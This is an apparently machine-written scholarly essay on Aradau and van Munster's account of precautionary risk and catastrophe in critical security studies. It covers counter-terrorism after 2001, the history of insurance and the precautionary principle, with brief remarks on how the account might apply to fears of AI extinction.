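# Catastrophe and Precaution in Critical Security Studies, and How Far the Account Fits AI Extinction Risk

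## Foucault's idea of a dispositif and how it reached security studies

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Western governments went to war, held suspects without trial and extended surveillance to whole populations to stop attacks that nobody could predict. In *Governing Terrorism through Risk* (2007), the international relations scholars Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster traced these measures to a common way of governing, which treats certain futures as so terrible that the state must avoid them by any means, even without proof. By 2011 they had extended the account to climate change and pandemics.

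Some AI researchers, company heads and politicians now warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and they back laws, company rules and outright bans to prevent it. At first the account seems to fit these warnings well, because nobody has ever observed the event they fear and there are no past cases from which to estimate the odds. Anyone who suspects that fear of AI extinction serves some other political purpose can also use the account's vocabulary. It is less clear that the account still fits on closer inspection, because Aradau and van Munster wrote about an enemy who had already attacked, and many of the people who worry about AI put a probability on the catastrophe.

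That number matters because the account is ambiguous about whether governments facing catastrophe replace calculation with imagination and precaution or add them to it. Published probabilities of human extinction are a problem for the account on the first reading, but roughly what one would expect on the second.

### Speeches and routines

Aradau and van Munster work in critical security studies, a branch of international relations. Earlier security scholars took threats largely as given and asked how states should meet them. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the field, quotes one of them defining the subject as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". Critical scholars ask how something comes to count as a security problem, who has the standing to declare it one, and what that declaration permits. Croft, in *European non traditional security theory*, names three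 prominent European strands. One, which Ken Booth and Richard Wyn Jones developed, focuses on human emancipation. The other two differ over where security happens, and the 2007 article starts from that difference.

Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, of the "Copenhagen School", argue that calling something a threat to survival is an act, which they call securitization. They borrow from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences perform actions, as when a person marries by saying "I do" at a wedding. In securitization, a speaker with authority declares that something precious faces destruction, and if the relevant audience agrees, measures become acceptable that ordinary politics would have ruled out. When Tony Blair made the case for invading Iraq in 2003, he was the speaker, Saddam Hussein's supposed weapons were the threat, and the invasion was the exceptional measure. It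 is less clear who the audience was, since Parliament voted for the war but the public was never persuaded. The survey treats this as a general weakness, because the theory requires an audience to accept the threat, but its founders never settled who the audience is or how a researcher could tell that it had accepted. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the approach to AI, analysing twenty-five American speech acts.

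The French scholar Didier Bigo thinks much security work is done without speech. A border officer checks a traveller against a database, an analyst ranks this month's dangers above last month's, and a police force swaps files with its neighbour. These officials settle who is dangerous without anyone declaring an emergency. Bigo calls them managers of unease and thinks much of their authority comes from statistics. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), an encyclopaedia essay he wrote with four co-authors, argues that the Copenhagen School listens too closely to politicians and neglects know-how, gestures and technology. Its main evidence is a slow change that no single speech could explain. From the 1970s, police forces took on more work abroad and soldiers took on more at home, largely because rival agencies were competing for tasks and money. Once the army had joined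 in domestic counter-terrorism, the old division of labour did not simply return when the emergency passed.

In counter-terrorism after 2001, the invasion of Iraq and the camp at Guantánamo Bay look like the Copenhagen School's exceptional measures, while biometric identity cards and passenger screening look like Bigo's routines. Aradau and van Munster wrote that the war on terror "spans the whole space between the two definitions of securitisation". They wanted one concept that covered both, and found it in Michel Foucault's idea of a dispositif.

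### What a dispositif contains

In the late 1970s, the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault spent much of his time studying government in a wide sense, meaning any deliberate attempt to shape how people behave, whether by a ministry, a doctor, a school or an insurance company. He called this field of study governmentality, usually summarized as "the conduct of conduct". Aradau and van Munster divide it into rationalities and technologies. Rationalities are ways of thinking about a problem that make it look manageable. Technologies are the means of acting on it, including forms, fences and statistical tables as well as machines.

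A dispositif is a set of connected elements. In an interview, Foucault said these may include discourses, institutions, buildings, regulatory decisions, laws, administrative measures, scientific statements, and philosophical, moral or philanthropic propositions, and that a dispositif includes the unsaid as much as the said. *What is a Dispositive?* (Bussolini, 2010) draws two further points from the same interview. The first is that the relations between the elements matter more than the elements themselves, so one law or hospital can belong to several dispositifs at once. The second is that a dispositif forms at a particular moment in response to an emergency, which gives it a strategic purpose. English translators have often used "apparatus", but Foucault kept a separate French word, *appareil*, for the machinery of the state, and a dispositif extends well beyond the state.

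Flood defence is a simple example of a dispositif. Some years after a river floods a town, the town has gauges upstream, an embankment, a law against building on the water meadows, a map of the flood zone, insurers who charge more inside that zone, a siren, and a shared sense that responsible householders read the council's leaflet. One rationality connects these, the idea that floods have a frequency. Hydrologists define the hundred-year flood as the height that the river has a one per cent chance of reaching in any given year. Once the town accepts that figure, an engineer can decide how high to build, and an insurer can calculate that a house at that height has about a 26 per cent chance of flooding at least once during a thirty-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰). The embankment, the map and the premium are technologies. They act on people as well as on water, because a family inside the flood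 zone becomes an at-risk household, with bills and duties that a family across the road does not have. Some of the arrangement goes unsaid, such as whose fields flood when the embankment holds.

Now suppose the townspeople come to believe that a new dam upstream might burst. The dispositif changes, though most of its parts stay the same. The townspeople still have the siren, the map and the leaflet, but no dam of that design has ever burst, so they can't estimate a hundred-year flood from past failures and use it to set the height of the wall. The council may start to demand that the dam's owner prove it safe.

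It is hard to say what a dispositif excludes, since its elements can include buildings, laws, philosophy and silence. Hardy, in *Alea Capta Est*, finds the concept still "quite vague" in social and political theory. Its use is limited, though only loosely, by the need to name the emergency a dispositif responds to and show how its elements are connected.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to show the connections for AI by counting words. They took official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025, and linked two terms when they tended to occur within fifteen words of each other. All three governments discuss safety, but the word was most closely linked to "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. The most influential European terms concerned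 certification, chiefly "conformity assessment" and "notified body", an organisation that checks products before sale. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three are governing different objects under one name. The study neatly applies the idea that arrangement matters more than parts, but it examines only vocabulary. It mixes statutes with executive orders and strategy papers, which would differ in wording even if one government had written them all, and counting words cannot capture what is left unsaid.

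### Risk as a way of ordering reality

Whether or not the river floods, the map of the blue zone sorts houses into two kinds and gives officials, insurers and owners different things to do about each. This is roughly what Aradau and van Munster mean when they call risk a way of ordering reality. They follow the sociologist Nikolas Rose, for whom risk is a family of practices for calculating probable futures and then intervening in the present to control them.

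Aradau and van Munster were arguing against Ulrich Beck, the German sociologist who held that modern industry had produced a "risk society". Beck thought that its characteristic dangers, such as the Chernobyl accident or global warming, could be neither predicted nor insured against, and that the authorities could only pretend to control them. After 2001 he added terrorism to these dangers. Aradau and van Munster object that Beck treats risk as something that simply exists in the world, and so has little to say about what officials do with it. After 2001, officials faced a danger that they supposedly could not know, yet they showed "an insatiable quest for knowledge" through profiling, intelligence and surveillance. Aradau and van Munster set aside the question of whether these techniques work. In their view, such techniques always fail eventually, and the failure creates demand for more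 of them.

None of this implies that the danger is imaginary. A scholar can describe the blue zone in detail without an opinion on how high the river will rise. In practice, though, scholars tend not to stay neutral. *Counter-Terrorism and the Counterfactual*, for example, studies Prevent, the British programme against "radicalisation". Its stated aim is to leave aside whether a radicalisation process exists and to ask what the idea allows officials to do. Yet it also likens the process to dark matter, which theorists posit to fill a gap, and speaks of its "invention", which will lead readers to doubt that the process exists.

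Aradau and van Munster also go beyond neutrality, holding that terrorism's catastrophic and uncertain character is not intrinsic to it but emerged from a contest over how to represent it. That is arguable for terrorism, since attacks vary enormously and most kill few people. It is much harder to accept as a general rule, because a danger that really could kill everyone could do so however people represented it.

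Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) uses a favourite illustration of securitization theory: far more people die each year in traffic than in terrorist attacks, yet only terrorism has served to justify suspended rights and continuous war. The comparison is a good one, but it is awkward in a related way, because it relies on casualty figures, an ordinary objective measure of danger. Calling a fear disproportionate requires such a measure, and there isn't one for AI extinction.

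Researchers who study human extinction have mostly not had this argument. In *Existential security*, Hobson (2023) attributes the field's belief in objective risks to its roots in positivism and rationalism and its limited contact with social theory and critical work on security.

### Genealogy

Aradau and van Munster's 2011 book is subtitled "Genealogies of the Unknown". A genealogy, in the sense Foucault took from Nietzsche, is a history that makes a present arrangement look less inevitable by showing how it formed from old conflicts and borrowed techniques.

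The 2007 article gives a short history of insurance, drawing on the French historians of social policy Jacques Donzelot and François Ewald. The French Revolution had made citizens equal before the law, but many of them owned nothing and had to sell their labour to people who did. The Republic struggled to justify why citizens who were politically sovereign remained poor, and in 1848 the workers of Paris rose up. Industrial accidents made the conflict worse because each one raised the question of who was to blame. Insurance treated accidents as a regular feature of work with a known rate, so a fund could pay injured workers without anybody having to find their employers guilty. This eased the conflict without changing who owned the factories. Later, neo-liberal governments shifted the burden back toward individuals, who were now supposed to buy their own cover. Insurance alone no longer seemed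 enough when dangers emerged that had no known rate and caused harm no payment could repair.

An idea can have a murky origin and still be correct, so this history does not show that accident insurance was a mistake or that machines never crushed anyone's hand. Readers have likewise mistaken Foucault's best-known genealogy, his history of sexuality, for a refutation. As Downing (2008) explains in *The Cambridge Introduction to Michel Foucault*, it does not deny that the Victorians were prudish, but adds that they also talked about sex, classified it and confessed to it incessantly. A genealogy of the fear of AI extinction could similarly reveal a lot about where the fear came from and still leave open whether AI will kill people.

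Foucault did not think that a new dispositif abolishes the previous one. In Bussolini's reading, the modern concern with sexuality was added to an older system of marriage and kinship, weakening it but leaving much of it in place. Anyone who uses the concept should therefore expect calculation to survive the arrival of precaution. Aradau and van Munster mostly write as if it does, describing the new form of risk as "grafted upon" existing techniques. But they also write that its rationalities "replace" those of insurance, which is a much stronger claim.

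### The authors and their texts

In 2007 Aradau taught at the Open University in Britain and van Munster at the University of Southern Denmark; he later moved to the Danish Institute for International Studies. Before writing about terrorism, both had worked on subjects familiar to securitization scholars. Aradau had studied human trafficking, and van Munster later published a book on how the European Union turned immigration into a security matter.

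The 2007 article, in the *European Journal of International Relations*, introduced "precautionary risk" and its four features: zero risk, worst-case scenarios, a shifted burden of proof, and serious and irreversible damage. *Taming the future* (2008), a chapter on the same dispositif, followed in the collection *Risk and the War on Terror*. Aradau's essay *The Myth of Preparedness* (2010) examined emergency exercises, in which officials and volunteers act out an attack that has not happened. *Politics of Catastrophe* (2011) is the fullest statement. It covers disasters in general, with much more on imagination and on conjecture, meaning reasoning from small signs to a plausible story. Its reviewer in *Society and Space* admired the range but regretted that Aradau and van Munster left the ethics of governing catastrophe to their readers. *The Time/Space of Preparedness* and *The Securitization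 of Catastrophic Events* (both 2012) returned to exercises.

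## Precautionary risk: acting without proof against irreversible harm

Accident insurance calmed French industrial politics through simple arithmetic. Suppose a trade employs 10,000 people, and about 20 of them lose a hand in machines every year. If a fund pays 5,000 francs for each hand, it needs 100,000 francs a year, or ten francs from every worker. The number of accidents will vary, but if they happen independently it will usually stay between 11 and 29, and a modest reserve will cover the bad years. Nobody needs to predict who will be injured or decide whether the foreman was to blame.

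The fund works only if its managers can recognise the harm and know roughly how often it happens. Money must also repair the harm, at least in the sense that everybody agrees to treat the matter as closed. And the accidents can't all happen at once, because each year the uninjured workers pay for the injured ones. Aradau and van Munster sum up the insurer's ways of thinking as risk identification, risk reduction and risk spreading. In a factory, that means finding out which machines hurt people, fitting guards to them, and sharing the cost of the accidents that still happen.

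Insurance also changed ideas of responsibility. For most of the nineteenth century, an injured French worker had to show that somebody was at fault or bear the loss alone. Ewald, in *Filosofía de la Precaución*, written while he was at the French insurers' federation, dates this regime from 1804, the year of Napoleon's Civil Code. He thinks solidarity based on risk took over during the twentieth century, and that a third arrangement is now forming around precaution. Solidarity had a weakness from the start, because insurers also sort people into high-risk and low-risk groups, a technique also used in police profiling, and those at low risk may wonder why they are paying for the others.

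### Harm without limit, odds without a basis

In the 1990s Ewald argued that insurance could no longer handle some risks at either extreme of scale. The very small ones were biological and food-related hazards, which might work invisibly for decades, and the very large ones were technological catastrophes. Aradau and van Munster take over his "two infinities" but change the idea with little comment. Their "double infinity" describes two properties of a single danger: it could do catastrophic, irreparable harm, and nobody can say how likely it is.

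Insurers can often cope with either property alone. They can share a huge loss among many companies if they know the odds, and if the loss is small they can guess the odds and add a margin. When they know neither the odds nor the limit of the loss, they have no basis for calculating a premium.

The word "infinity" is used loosely here. In *The Precautionary Principle*, an essay that Aradau and van Munster cite, Runciman (2004) allows that an asteroid big enough to kill everyone might belong in a category of its own, even if the odds were slight. He finds it extremely implausible that terrorism poses a threat of that kind. Aradau and van Munster can accept this, since they claim only that officials came to represent terrorism as such a threat. They also insist that infinity is not the same as incalculability, and note that insurers have kept finding ways to cover terrorism, partly by passing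 the risk to investors.

They use no algebra, but a simple inequality shows how this way of thinking changes the role of evidence. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *L* the harm it would do, and *C* the cost of preventing it. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning recommends prevention when *pL* > *C*, so intelligence reports matter because they change *p*. If *L* has no upper limit, however, any *p* above zero justifies prevention, and intelligence can't affect the decision unless it reduces *p* to zero. The argument is also fragile, because prevention can cause disasters of its own. If an invasion carries even a slight chance of limitless harm, say by scattering weapons among people who would use them, both sides of the inequality are infinite and it no longer recommends anything.

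Beck had also concluded that such dangers cannot be insured against. Aradau and van Munster reject his view that risks simply exist in the world and side with Ewald, whose line "Nothing is a risk in itself; there is no risk in reality" opens *Risk, calculable and incalculable* (Lupton 2009). Their disagreement with Beck may be smaller than it looks, because in a later essay, *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, he defines risk as the anticipation of catastrophe, not catastrophe itself. He adds that anticipation "necessitates precaution", and his example of precaution, spending a cent today to save a euro tomorrow, is a calculation.

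### Prudence and precaution

Precaution in Ewald's sense means acting on a danger that, in a phrase Aradau and van Munster borrow from him, one can "apprehend without being able to assess". They therefore call it the exact opposite of prudence, by which they mean taking care about things one already understands, as when a driver fits winter tyres because cars skid on ice. Ewald himself treats precaution as the newest kind of prudence, but the disagreement is mostly verbal, since he uses "prudence" for any human attitude to uncertainty. Aradau and van Munster also distinguish precaution from the neo-liberal advice to buy your own insurance, which assumes that somebody can price it.

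Scientists have an awkward role under precaution. Under insurance, officials asked them for a rate. Ewald (2002) writes in *The return of Descartes’s malicious demon* that under precaution science is "consulted less for the knowledge it offers than for the doubt it insinuates".

### The principle as diplomats wrote it

The precautionary principle appeared first in environmental law. West German officials developed the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, in the early 1970s, and versions of it appeared in the United Nations' World Charter for Nature in 1982 and at a North Sea conference in 1984. The best-known wording is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, whose signatories agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. In 2000 the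 European Commission, which had adopted the principle for the environment, set out when to invoke it more widely. Scientific information must be "insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain", and there must be indications that the possible effects on the environment, or on human, animal or plant health, are dangerous and "inconsistent with the chosen level of protection".

Both formulations are fairly mild. The Rio signatories said that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures. The Commission asked for some indication of danger and left politicians to choose the level of protection. Aradau and van Munster make the principle sound more radical. They quote the Rio text without the word "full", but nobody ever has full certainty, so acting without it is much less radical than acting without any. They also explain the principle with a passage from the writer Helene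 Guldberg, who says it asks regulators to act even after tests have found no evidence of harm. Guldberg was criticizing the principle, in an article called "Challenging the Precautionary Principle", so their explanation comes partly from an opponent.

### The four features

Aradau and van Munster name their four features briefly and don't clearly separate them, so defining each one exactly takes some reconstruction. The harm is the easiest place to start, since the rest follows from it.

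*Serious and irreversible damage* means harm so grave that no payment could restore what it destroyed. Insurers had tolerated a risk as long as somebody could repair the damage. If nobody can, spreading the risk is pointless because there is no repair cost to share. The Rio signatories wrote "serious *or* irreversible", so Aradau and van Munster's "and" covers a narrower set of dangers. They link such harm to "infinite justice", the Bush administration's first name for its campaign in Afghanistan, and suggest that immeasurable harm invites immeasurable punishment. This link relies more on wordplay than on argument, and the Pentagon soon dropped the name.

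Officials rely on the *worst-case scenario* when they base decisions on the worst outcome they can coherently describe, rather than on the most likely outcome or a probability-weighted average. This replaces risk identification, which depends on past cases. For example, the journalist Ron Suskind reported Vice-President Dick Cheney's view that the United States should treat a one per cent chance of an enemy obtaining nuclear weapons as a certainty.

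*Zero risk* means that no level of the risk is acceptable and that the government must do whatever it takes to avoid it. This goal replaces risk reduction. A factory inspector could count halving the number of lost hands as a success, but an interior minister cannot campaign on having halved the number of massacres. Aradau and van Munster link zero risk to the "shoot-to-kill" policy of the British police, who in July 2005 killed Jean Charles de Menezes, an electrician with no connection to terrorism, on a London Underground train. But Aradau and van Munster also write that officials plan for emergencies because they realise that the catastrophe *will* happen, and a government that believed this could hardly think zero risk was attainable.

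Under a *shifted burden of proof*, suspects must prove that they or their activities are safe, and the authorities no longer have to prove that they are dangerous. Aradau and van Munster do not match this feature to anything on the insurers' list, but it brings back the blame that the accident fund had made unnecessary and attaches it to people before they have done anything.

### Iraq, Belmarsh and the unexceptional bombers

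In April 2002 Tony Blair told the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, that responsible science and policymaking "operate on the precautionary principle". Two years later he needed a similar argument to defend the invasion of Iraq, because nearly a year after it began nobody had found the weapons that were supposed to justify it. In *It is my task to expose the global threat*, a speech to his constituents, Blair (2004) conceded that sensible people might have judged Saddam Hussein to be no direct threat to Britain. But he argued that the attacks of 11 September had "altered crucially the balance of risk", and said he was not prepared to run this risk. He asked his listeners to put themselves in his position and decide whether they would rather he acted on the intelligence, even if it proved wrong, or did nothing and hoped. If he did nothing and the intelligence was right, he asked,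 "how forgiving will people be?"

This is not quite the pure case of political decision detached from expertise that Aradau and van Munster describe. Runciman, working from a fuller text, reports that Blair asked people to sit in his seat while discussing putting armed guards around Heathrow airport after a warning of an attack that never came. Guarding an airport unnecessarily does far less harm than fighting a mistaken war. Runciman also notes that in its September 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons, the government did not mention risk and simply judged the intelligence to be true. Aradau and van Munster themselves see Blair wavering between relying on intelligence and later appealing to its uncertainty. He may therefore have gone to war on evidence he believed, or at least presented as true, and turned to precaution only once that evidence had failed.

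Aradau and van Munster's example of the shifted burden of proof is Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London. After 2001 the British government held foreign terrorist suspects there without trial or time limit if it could not deport them. Aradau and van Munster cite a newspaper story that said the evidence included a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels. They conclude that the strength of the evidence no longer mattered and that the prisoners had to prove themselves harmless. But the law required the Home Secretary to have reasonable grounds for suspicion, which a special tribunal could review, partly in secret. In 2004 the tribunal cancelled the detention of a Libyan, called M in the court papers, because the grounds were inadequate. Parliament had greatly lowered the standard of proof without quite reversing the burden, though the difference may have meant little to a prisoner who was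 not allowed to see the evidence. In December 2004 Britain's highest court ruled that the scheme breached human rights law, and Parliament replaced it with control orders, which restricted suspects outside prison. The courts therefore deferred less to administrators than Aradau and van Munster's account might lead one to expect.

Their surveillance example fits better. Profiling looks for features that past offenders shared. Gordon Woo, an analyst at the firm Risk Management Solutions, worried about people whose commitment to a terrorist cause came and went, and who had no long record of radical links. The Home Office's account of the London bombings of 7 July 2005 found nothing that marked out the four bombers beforehand and called them "unexceptional". If anyone could be the next terrorist, it makes some sense to watch everyone, and Aradau and van Munster point to identity cards, biometric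 identifiers, stop-and-search powers, and checks on all flights, with or without intelligence about them. Officials ended up with more data than they could use and predicted too many threats. Suspicion still fell unevenly. In the United States, it fell more heavily on Latin American immigrants, although nobody had evidence linking them to the attacks.

### Whether a war can be precautionary

Other writers had already noticed that advocates of war and environmentalists were starting to make similar arguments. *Precaution goes to war* (spiked, July 2002), published months before the invasion of Iraq, joked that the only difference between pre-emption and precaution was that Republicans were too embarrassed to say "precaution". The magazine disliked the precautionary principle and seems to have meant to embarrass both camps. It pointed out that Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary,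 spoke of "unknown unknowns", a phrase that Robin Grove-White, a leading advocate of the principle, had used about genetically modified crops in 2001.

In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) compare counter-terrorism with the regulation of health and environmental risks. Under the Bush administration's security strategy of September 2002, "rogue" states had to show that they held no weapons of mass destruction and sheltered no terrorist cells, or face possible attack. Stern and Wiener accept that officials should consider worst cases, but warn that acting only on them creates new dangers. They want officials to review counter-terrorism measures as they already review health and environmental rules, by weighing the risks a measure adds against those it removes.

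Some critics argue that this stretches the principle until it means something else. McLean, Patterson and Williams, in *Risk assessment, policy-making and the limits of knowledge*, name Aradau and van Munster among the scholars whose "precaution" is at odds with the environmental version. As they describe it, a regulator applying the environmental principle admits the limits of current knowledge, looks for alternatives, and keeps the response in proportion without aiming for zero risk. The regulator also asks those who introduce a new technology to persuade others that it is safe. The principle applies only once someone has noticed a sign of harm. In the early twentieth century, for example, factory inspectors reported that asbestos was making workers ill long before anyone had conclusive proof. On this description, the environmental principle contradicts the aim of zero risk. It also shifts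 the burden of proof, but places it on the person who wants to do something new.

Scholars disagree about who was doing something new in 2003. Stern and Wiener treat Iraq as the source of the risk and Washington as taking precautions. Earlier, McLean and Patterson had treated preventive war as the untested technology, and so required the United States to convince a sceptical Security Council that it was safe. McLean and colleagues point out that the European Union has bodies that can settle such disputes, but that no equivalent exists for wars. The economist John Quiggin's *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004) also counts ignorance against attacking, and argues for a rule against preventive war because governments tend to overestimate their own abilities. Quiggin grants that leaders are also ignorant of what will happen if they hold back, but argues that the two kinds of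 ignorance only seem symmetrical. The geographer Ben Anderson's *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* reserves "precaution" for proportionate action against a threat that somebody has already identified, and calls the Iraq war pre-emption because the threat had not yet taken shape.

Runciman answered the complaint about stretching the principle before most of these critics made it. He argues that precaution about the climate can also kill people, though using energy more responsibly seems benign compared with bombing civilians in Iraq. Cutting emissions slows growth, including in places where people need growth to live longer, so if the gloomy forecasts are wrong, some people will have died for little. The principle therefore cannot be reserved for good causes. Runciman concludes, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that it fails everywhere because it always justifies both more care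 and less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists a similar complaint, that such principles cannot guide decisions, among the standard objections.

Aradau and van Munster could more simply reply that they are describing how governments reasoned after 2001, whether or not Blair used the principle correctly. That would defend their description, but it wouldn't justify calling the reasoning precautionary, because at least one of their four features, zero risk, is missing from the Rio wording, which asks only for cost-effective measures. A government could therefore show all four features without ever mentioning precaution, and a statute that cites the precautionary principle could have little in common with Belmarsh.

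### Replaced or grafted

The 2007 article is most ambiguous about whether precautionary risk replaces earlier ways of managing risk or adds to them. Aradau and van Munster use "replace" for the insurer's rationalities and "grafted upon" for the old technologies of risk management. They add that precautionary risk "modified or supplemented" those technologies and did not end insurance.

Their distinction between rationalities and technologies of risk does not reconcile the two claims, because they write that the new dispositif "deploys already available rationalities *and* technologies of risk" and adds a precautionary element. On their account, then, officials did not throw out the insurer's thinking and keep only the insurer's tools. The text supports two readings. On the strong reading, precaution replaces calculation, so officials stop acting on estimates of likelihood once they see a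 danger as catastrophic and uncertain. On the weak reading, officials keep calculating and precaution changes how they use the results, for instance by lowering the evidence they require or by steering attention to rare disasters.

A better test of the two readings than whether government files contain estimates is whether a different estimate would have changed the decision, since officials can commission an estimate and ignore it. It would favour the strong reading if officials would have acted the same way on odds ten times lower, or had stopped asking for odds at all. It would favour the weak reading if estimates still determined which target to protect, how much to spend, or when to stop. Cheney's rule fits neither reading neatly, because the exact probability stops mattering above one per cent, but someone still has to work out whether it exceeds that threshold.

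Most of the evidence from the war on terror favours the weak reading. Aradau and van Munster concede that profiling remained essential and that security professionals always try the available techniques first. Even the choice of Iraq involved comparison, since fighting Iraq looked much less dangerous than fighting North Korea or Pakistan. Runciman cites a book about Downing Street during the war, which reports that Blair's private answer to "why Saddam?" was "Because we can". The best evidence for the strong reading is Blair's public argument, in which the failure to find weapons changed nothing because the threat itself was the issue.

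Officials and insurers have also continued to calculate the risks of other catastrophes. Anderson describes a model of infectious disease from Risk Management Solutions, Woo's firm. Its designers use measurements from records of real epidemics to generate roughly 2,000 hypothetical pandemics, which differ in how contagious and lethal the virus is, where it breaks out and how governments respond. They then estimate the losses across the whole set.

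## Conjecture, imagination and rehearsal: acting on an event nobody can predict

The designers of that pandemic model at least had records of real epidemics. In *Politics of Catastrophe* (2011), Aradau and van Munster ask what officials do when they have no such record, or when they believe that the next event will look nothing like the last one. Precaution was the organising idea of the 2007 article. In the book it is one of several policies, alongside prevention, preparedness and pursuit, and Aradau and van Munster look for a style of reasoning that connects them. The book also covers climate change and pandemics as well as terrorism. In all these cases, as Anderson puts it, "a future becomes cause and justification for some form of action" today, even though an event that has not happened cannot cause anything.

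### Why "catastrophe"

The word "catastrophe" comes from the Greek for an overturning. It suited Aradau and van Munster because the events they have in mind overturn what people expect, including the normal course of politics, and mark a limit past which experts can neither know nor manage what is coming. They therefore define catastrophe without mentioning a death toll, as "a particular way of governing future events" that nobody can predict but that may strike suddenly and cause irreversible damage.

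Aradau and van Munster grant that catastrophes have much in common with crises, disasters and risks. The four differ mainly in what officials can know. A risk has a rate, like the hundred-year flood. A disaster has usually happened already, or is at least of a familiar kind, so rescuers arriving after an earthquake know roughly what they will find. A crisis, from the Greek for a decision, is a moment when somebody has to choose, as when a government must either pay its creditors or default. The failure of the untried dam above the town is closer to a catastrophe in the book's sense, because it has no rate and no precedent, though it would become a disaster once it happened.

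This definition has some strange results. In 2007 a danger had to combine limitless harm with unknown odds. By 2011 the definition depends mostly on ignorance, so a horror that everybody sees coming hardly qualifies. When four bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, many people said they recognised at once the attack ministers had been warning of, which makes it a poor example of an overturning. Climate change also fits poorly, because scientists forecast it decades ago from well-understood physics, although the sudden collapse of an ice sheet would fit.

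In his *Introduction* to a collection on the sociology of disasters, Guggenheim distinguishes scholars who study how disasters affect politics from those who study how politics produces disasters. He puts scholars of preparedness in the second group, and Aradau and van Munster clearly belong with them. This approach risks neglecting the physical source of a disaster, such as a dam.

### Reading small signs

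Officials who have neither proof nor statistics can still conjecture. Aradau and van Munster take this idea from the Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg, who in 1979 compared the methods of Giovanni Morelli, Sherlock Holmes and Freud. Morelli, a nineteenth-century art critic, noticed that a copyist takes trouble over a master's celebrated smiles but paints earlobes and fingernails out of habit, so he identified painters by how they painted ears. Holmes did much the same with cigar ash, and Freud with slips of the tongue. All three built explanations, in a phrase Aradau and van Munster use, "out of apparently insignificant details". Aradau and van Munster also draw on Foucault's idea that very different kinds of knowledge can be used together even if they agree on little, so a neighbour's suspicion, a bank record and a psychologist's opinion can go into the same police file.

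Much counter-terrorism works this way. Aradau and van Munster, in *Estética da catástrofe*, a Portuguese translation of the book's sixth chapter, describe how British police advisers told businesses to watch for behaviour that seemed out of place or out of its normal rhythm. The American scheme iWatch asked the public to report people who draw or measure important buildings. Tăut (2015), in *Conversio ad phantasmata*, cites research showing that airline passenger screening can consider how a traveller paid for the ticket and which meal they chose.

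Ginzburg's detectives had an advantage over the police, though, because they were investigating things that had already happened. Somebody had painted the picture Morelli was trying to attribute, so a document might turn up and show who it was. A person photographing a station may be planning an attack, but if no attack follows, the police cannot tell whether they deterred one or bothered someone who was never planning one.

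Suspicious behaviour is also weak evidence of a planned attack, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that one visitor in a million to a city's landmarks is planning an attack, that every such planner photographs the exits, and that one innocent visitor in a hundred does too. Then only about one in 10,000 of the people photographing exits is dangerous. Aradau and van Munster report that police increasingly singled out photographers.

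It is hard to keep statistics entirely out of conjecture. One warning sign on the British list is a normal activity repeated abnormally often, which a shop assistant cannot spot without a rough idea of the normal frequency. Airline screening depends on correlations in enormous databases. Aradau and van Munster accept that nobody can sustain a clean division between statistical knowledge and the judgement of the senses. These points favour the weak reading.

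Their main objection is that once officials have put enough clues on a chart, the links multiply until nobody can make sense of it. The World Economic Forum's map of global risks draws lines between dangers, but a line does not mean that one causes the other. After 11 September an FBI agent telephoned the Whitney Museum in New York and asked to see a drawing by Mark Lombardi, a conceptual artist who charted the connections between finance and terrorism. The request suggests that the bureau had limited confidence in its own charts.

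### The plausible in place of the true

The official American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September concluded that "the most important failure was one of imagination", and officials took this as an instruction to be more imaginative. One of the book's examples is a group of science-fiction writers who advised the Department of Homeland Security. Aradau and van Munster argue that security experts now look for what is possible instead of what is probable, and what is plausible instead of what is true. Nobody can see or measure an attack that has not happened, so experts have to imagine one before they can understand it.

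The practice is older than the war on terror. Tăut quotes Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist, who in 1962 described the scenario as a device for "stimulating and disciplining the imagination". Tăut traces the practice back further, to the Second World War, when officials supposedly had to imagine the effects of German bombing because they could not calculate them. But British planners did calculate them. They used a few First World War raids to estimate about fifty casualties per ton of bombs, and by 1937 they expected 600,000 deaths in the first two months of a war. Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain over the whole war.

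Planners make a scenario plausible by adding detail. One British exercise guide set its emergency at 16:15 on Wednesday 16 February 2005, on a cold, dry afternoon with a breeze of about five miles an hour. Aradau, in *The Myth of Preparedness*, points out that such details make the event credible but have no bearing on the response. They also make the scenario less probable, because each detail is another condition the event has to meet. People tend to feel that detail makes a scenario more likely, which is a good reason not to treat plausibility as a rough guide to likelihood.

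Koch, Nanz and Pause, in *Imagined Scenarios of Disruption*, think that stories of disaster turn a vague anxiety into fear of something definite, which people can act on. But people can always imagine another disaster, so each new story may leave its audience more anxious. They write both that scenarios are replacing the calculation of probability and that older and newer ways of handling danger now overlap. Aradau and van Munster's texts contain the same ambiguity.

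Some of the book's own examples show people using imagination to support calculation. In 2009 the World Economic Forum advised experts not to tell people that a disaster had a 1 in 100 chance of happening next year, but that it had a better than 1 in 5 chance of happening within 25 years. Both figures describe the same risk, but people are much more likely to protect themselves after hearing the second. The insurer Swiss Re wrote in 2004 that prophecies had little practical use for managing risk, yet it filled the same report with full-page pictures taken mainly from science fiction. The firm Risk Management Solutions added three-dimensional models of bomb blasts in American cities to its probability estimates. In each case the organization still calculates the risk, and uses a picture or a longer time span to make the result persuasive.

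### Project Argus

Aradau and van Munster's third means, enactment, goes further than a story because participants have to act. In an exercise, they see and hear the future event as if it were happening, and planners draw on their reactions for the next plan.

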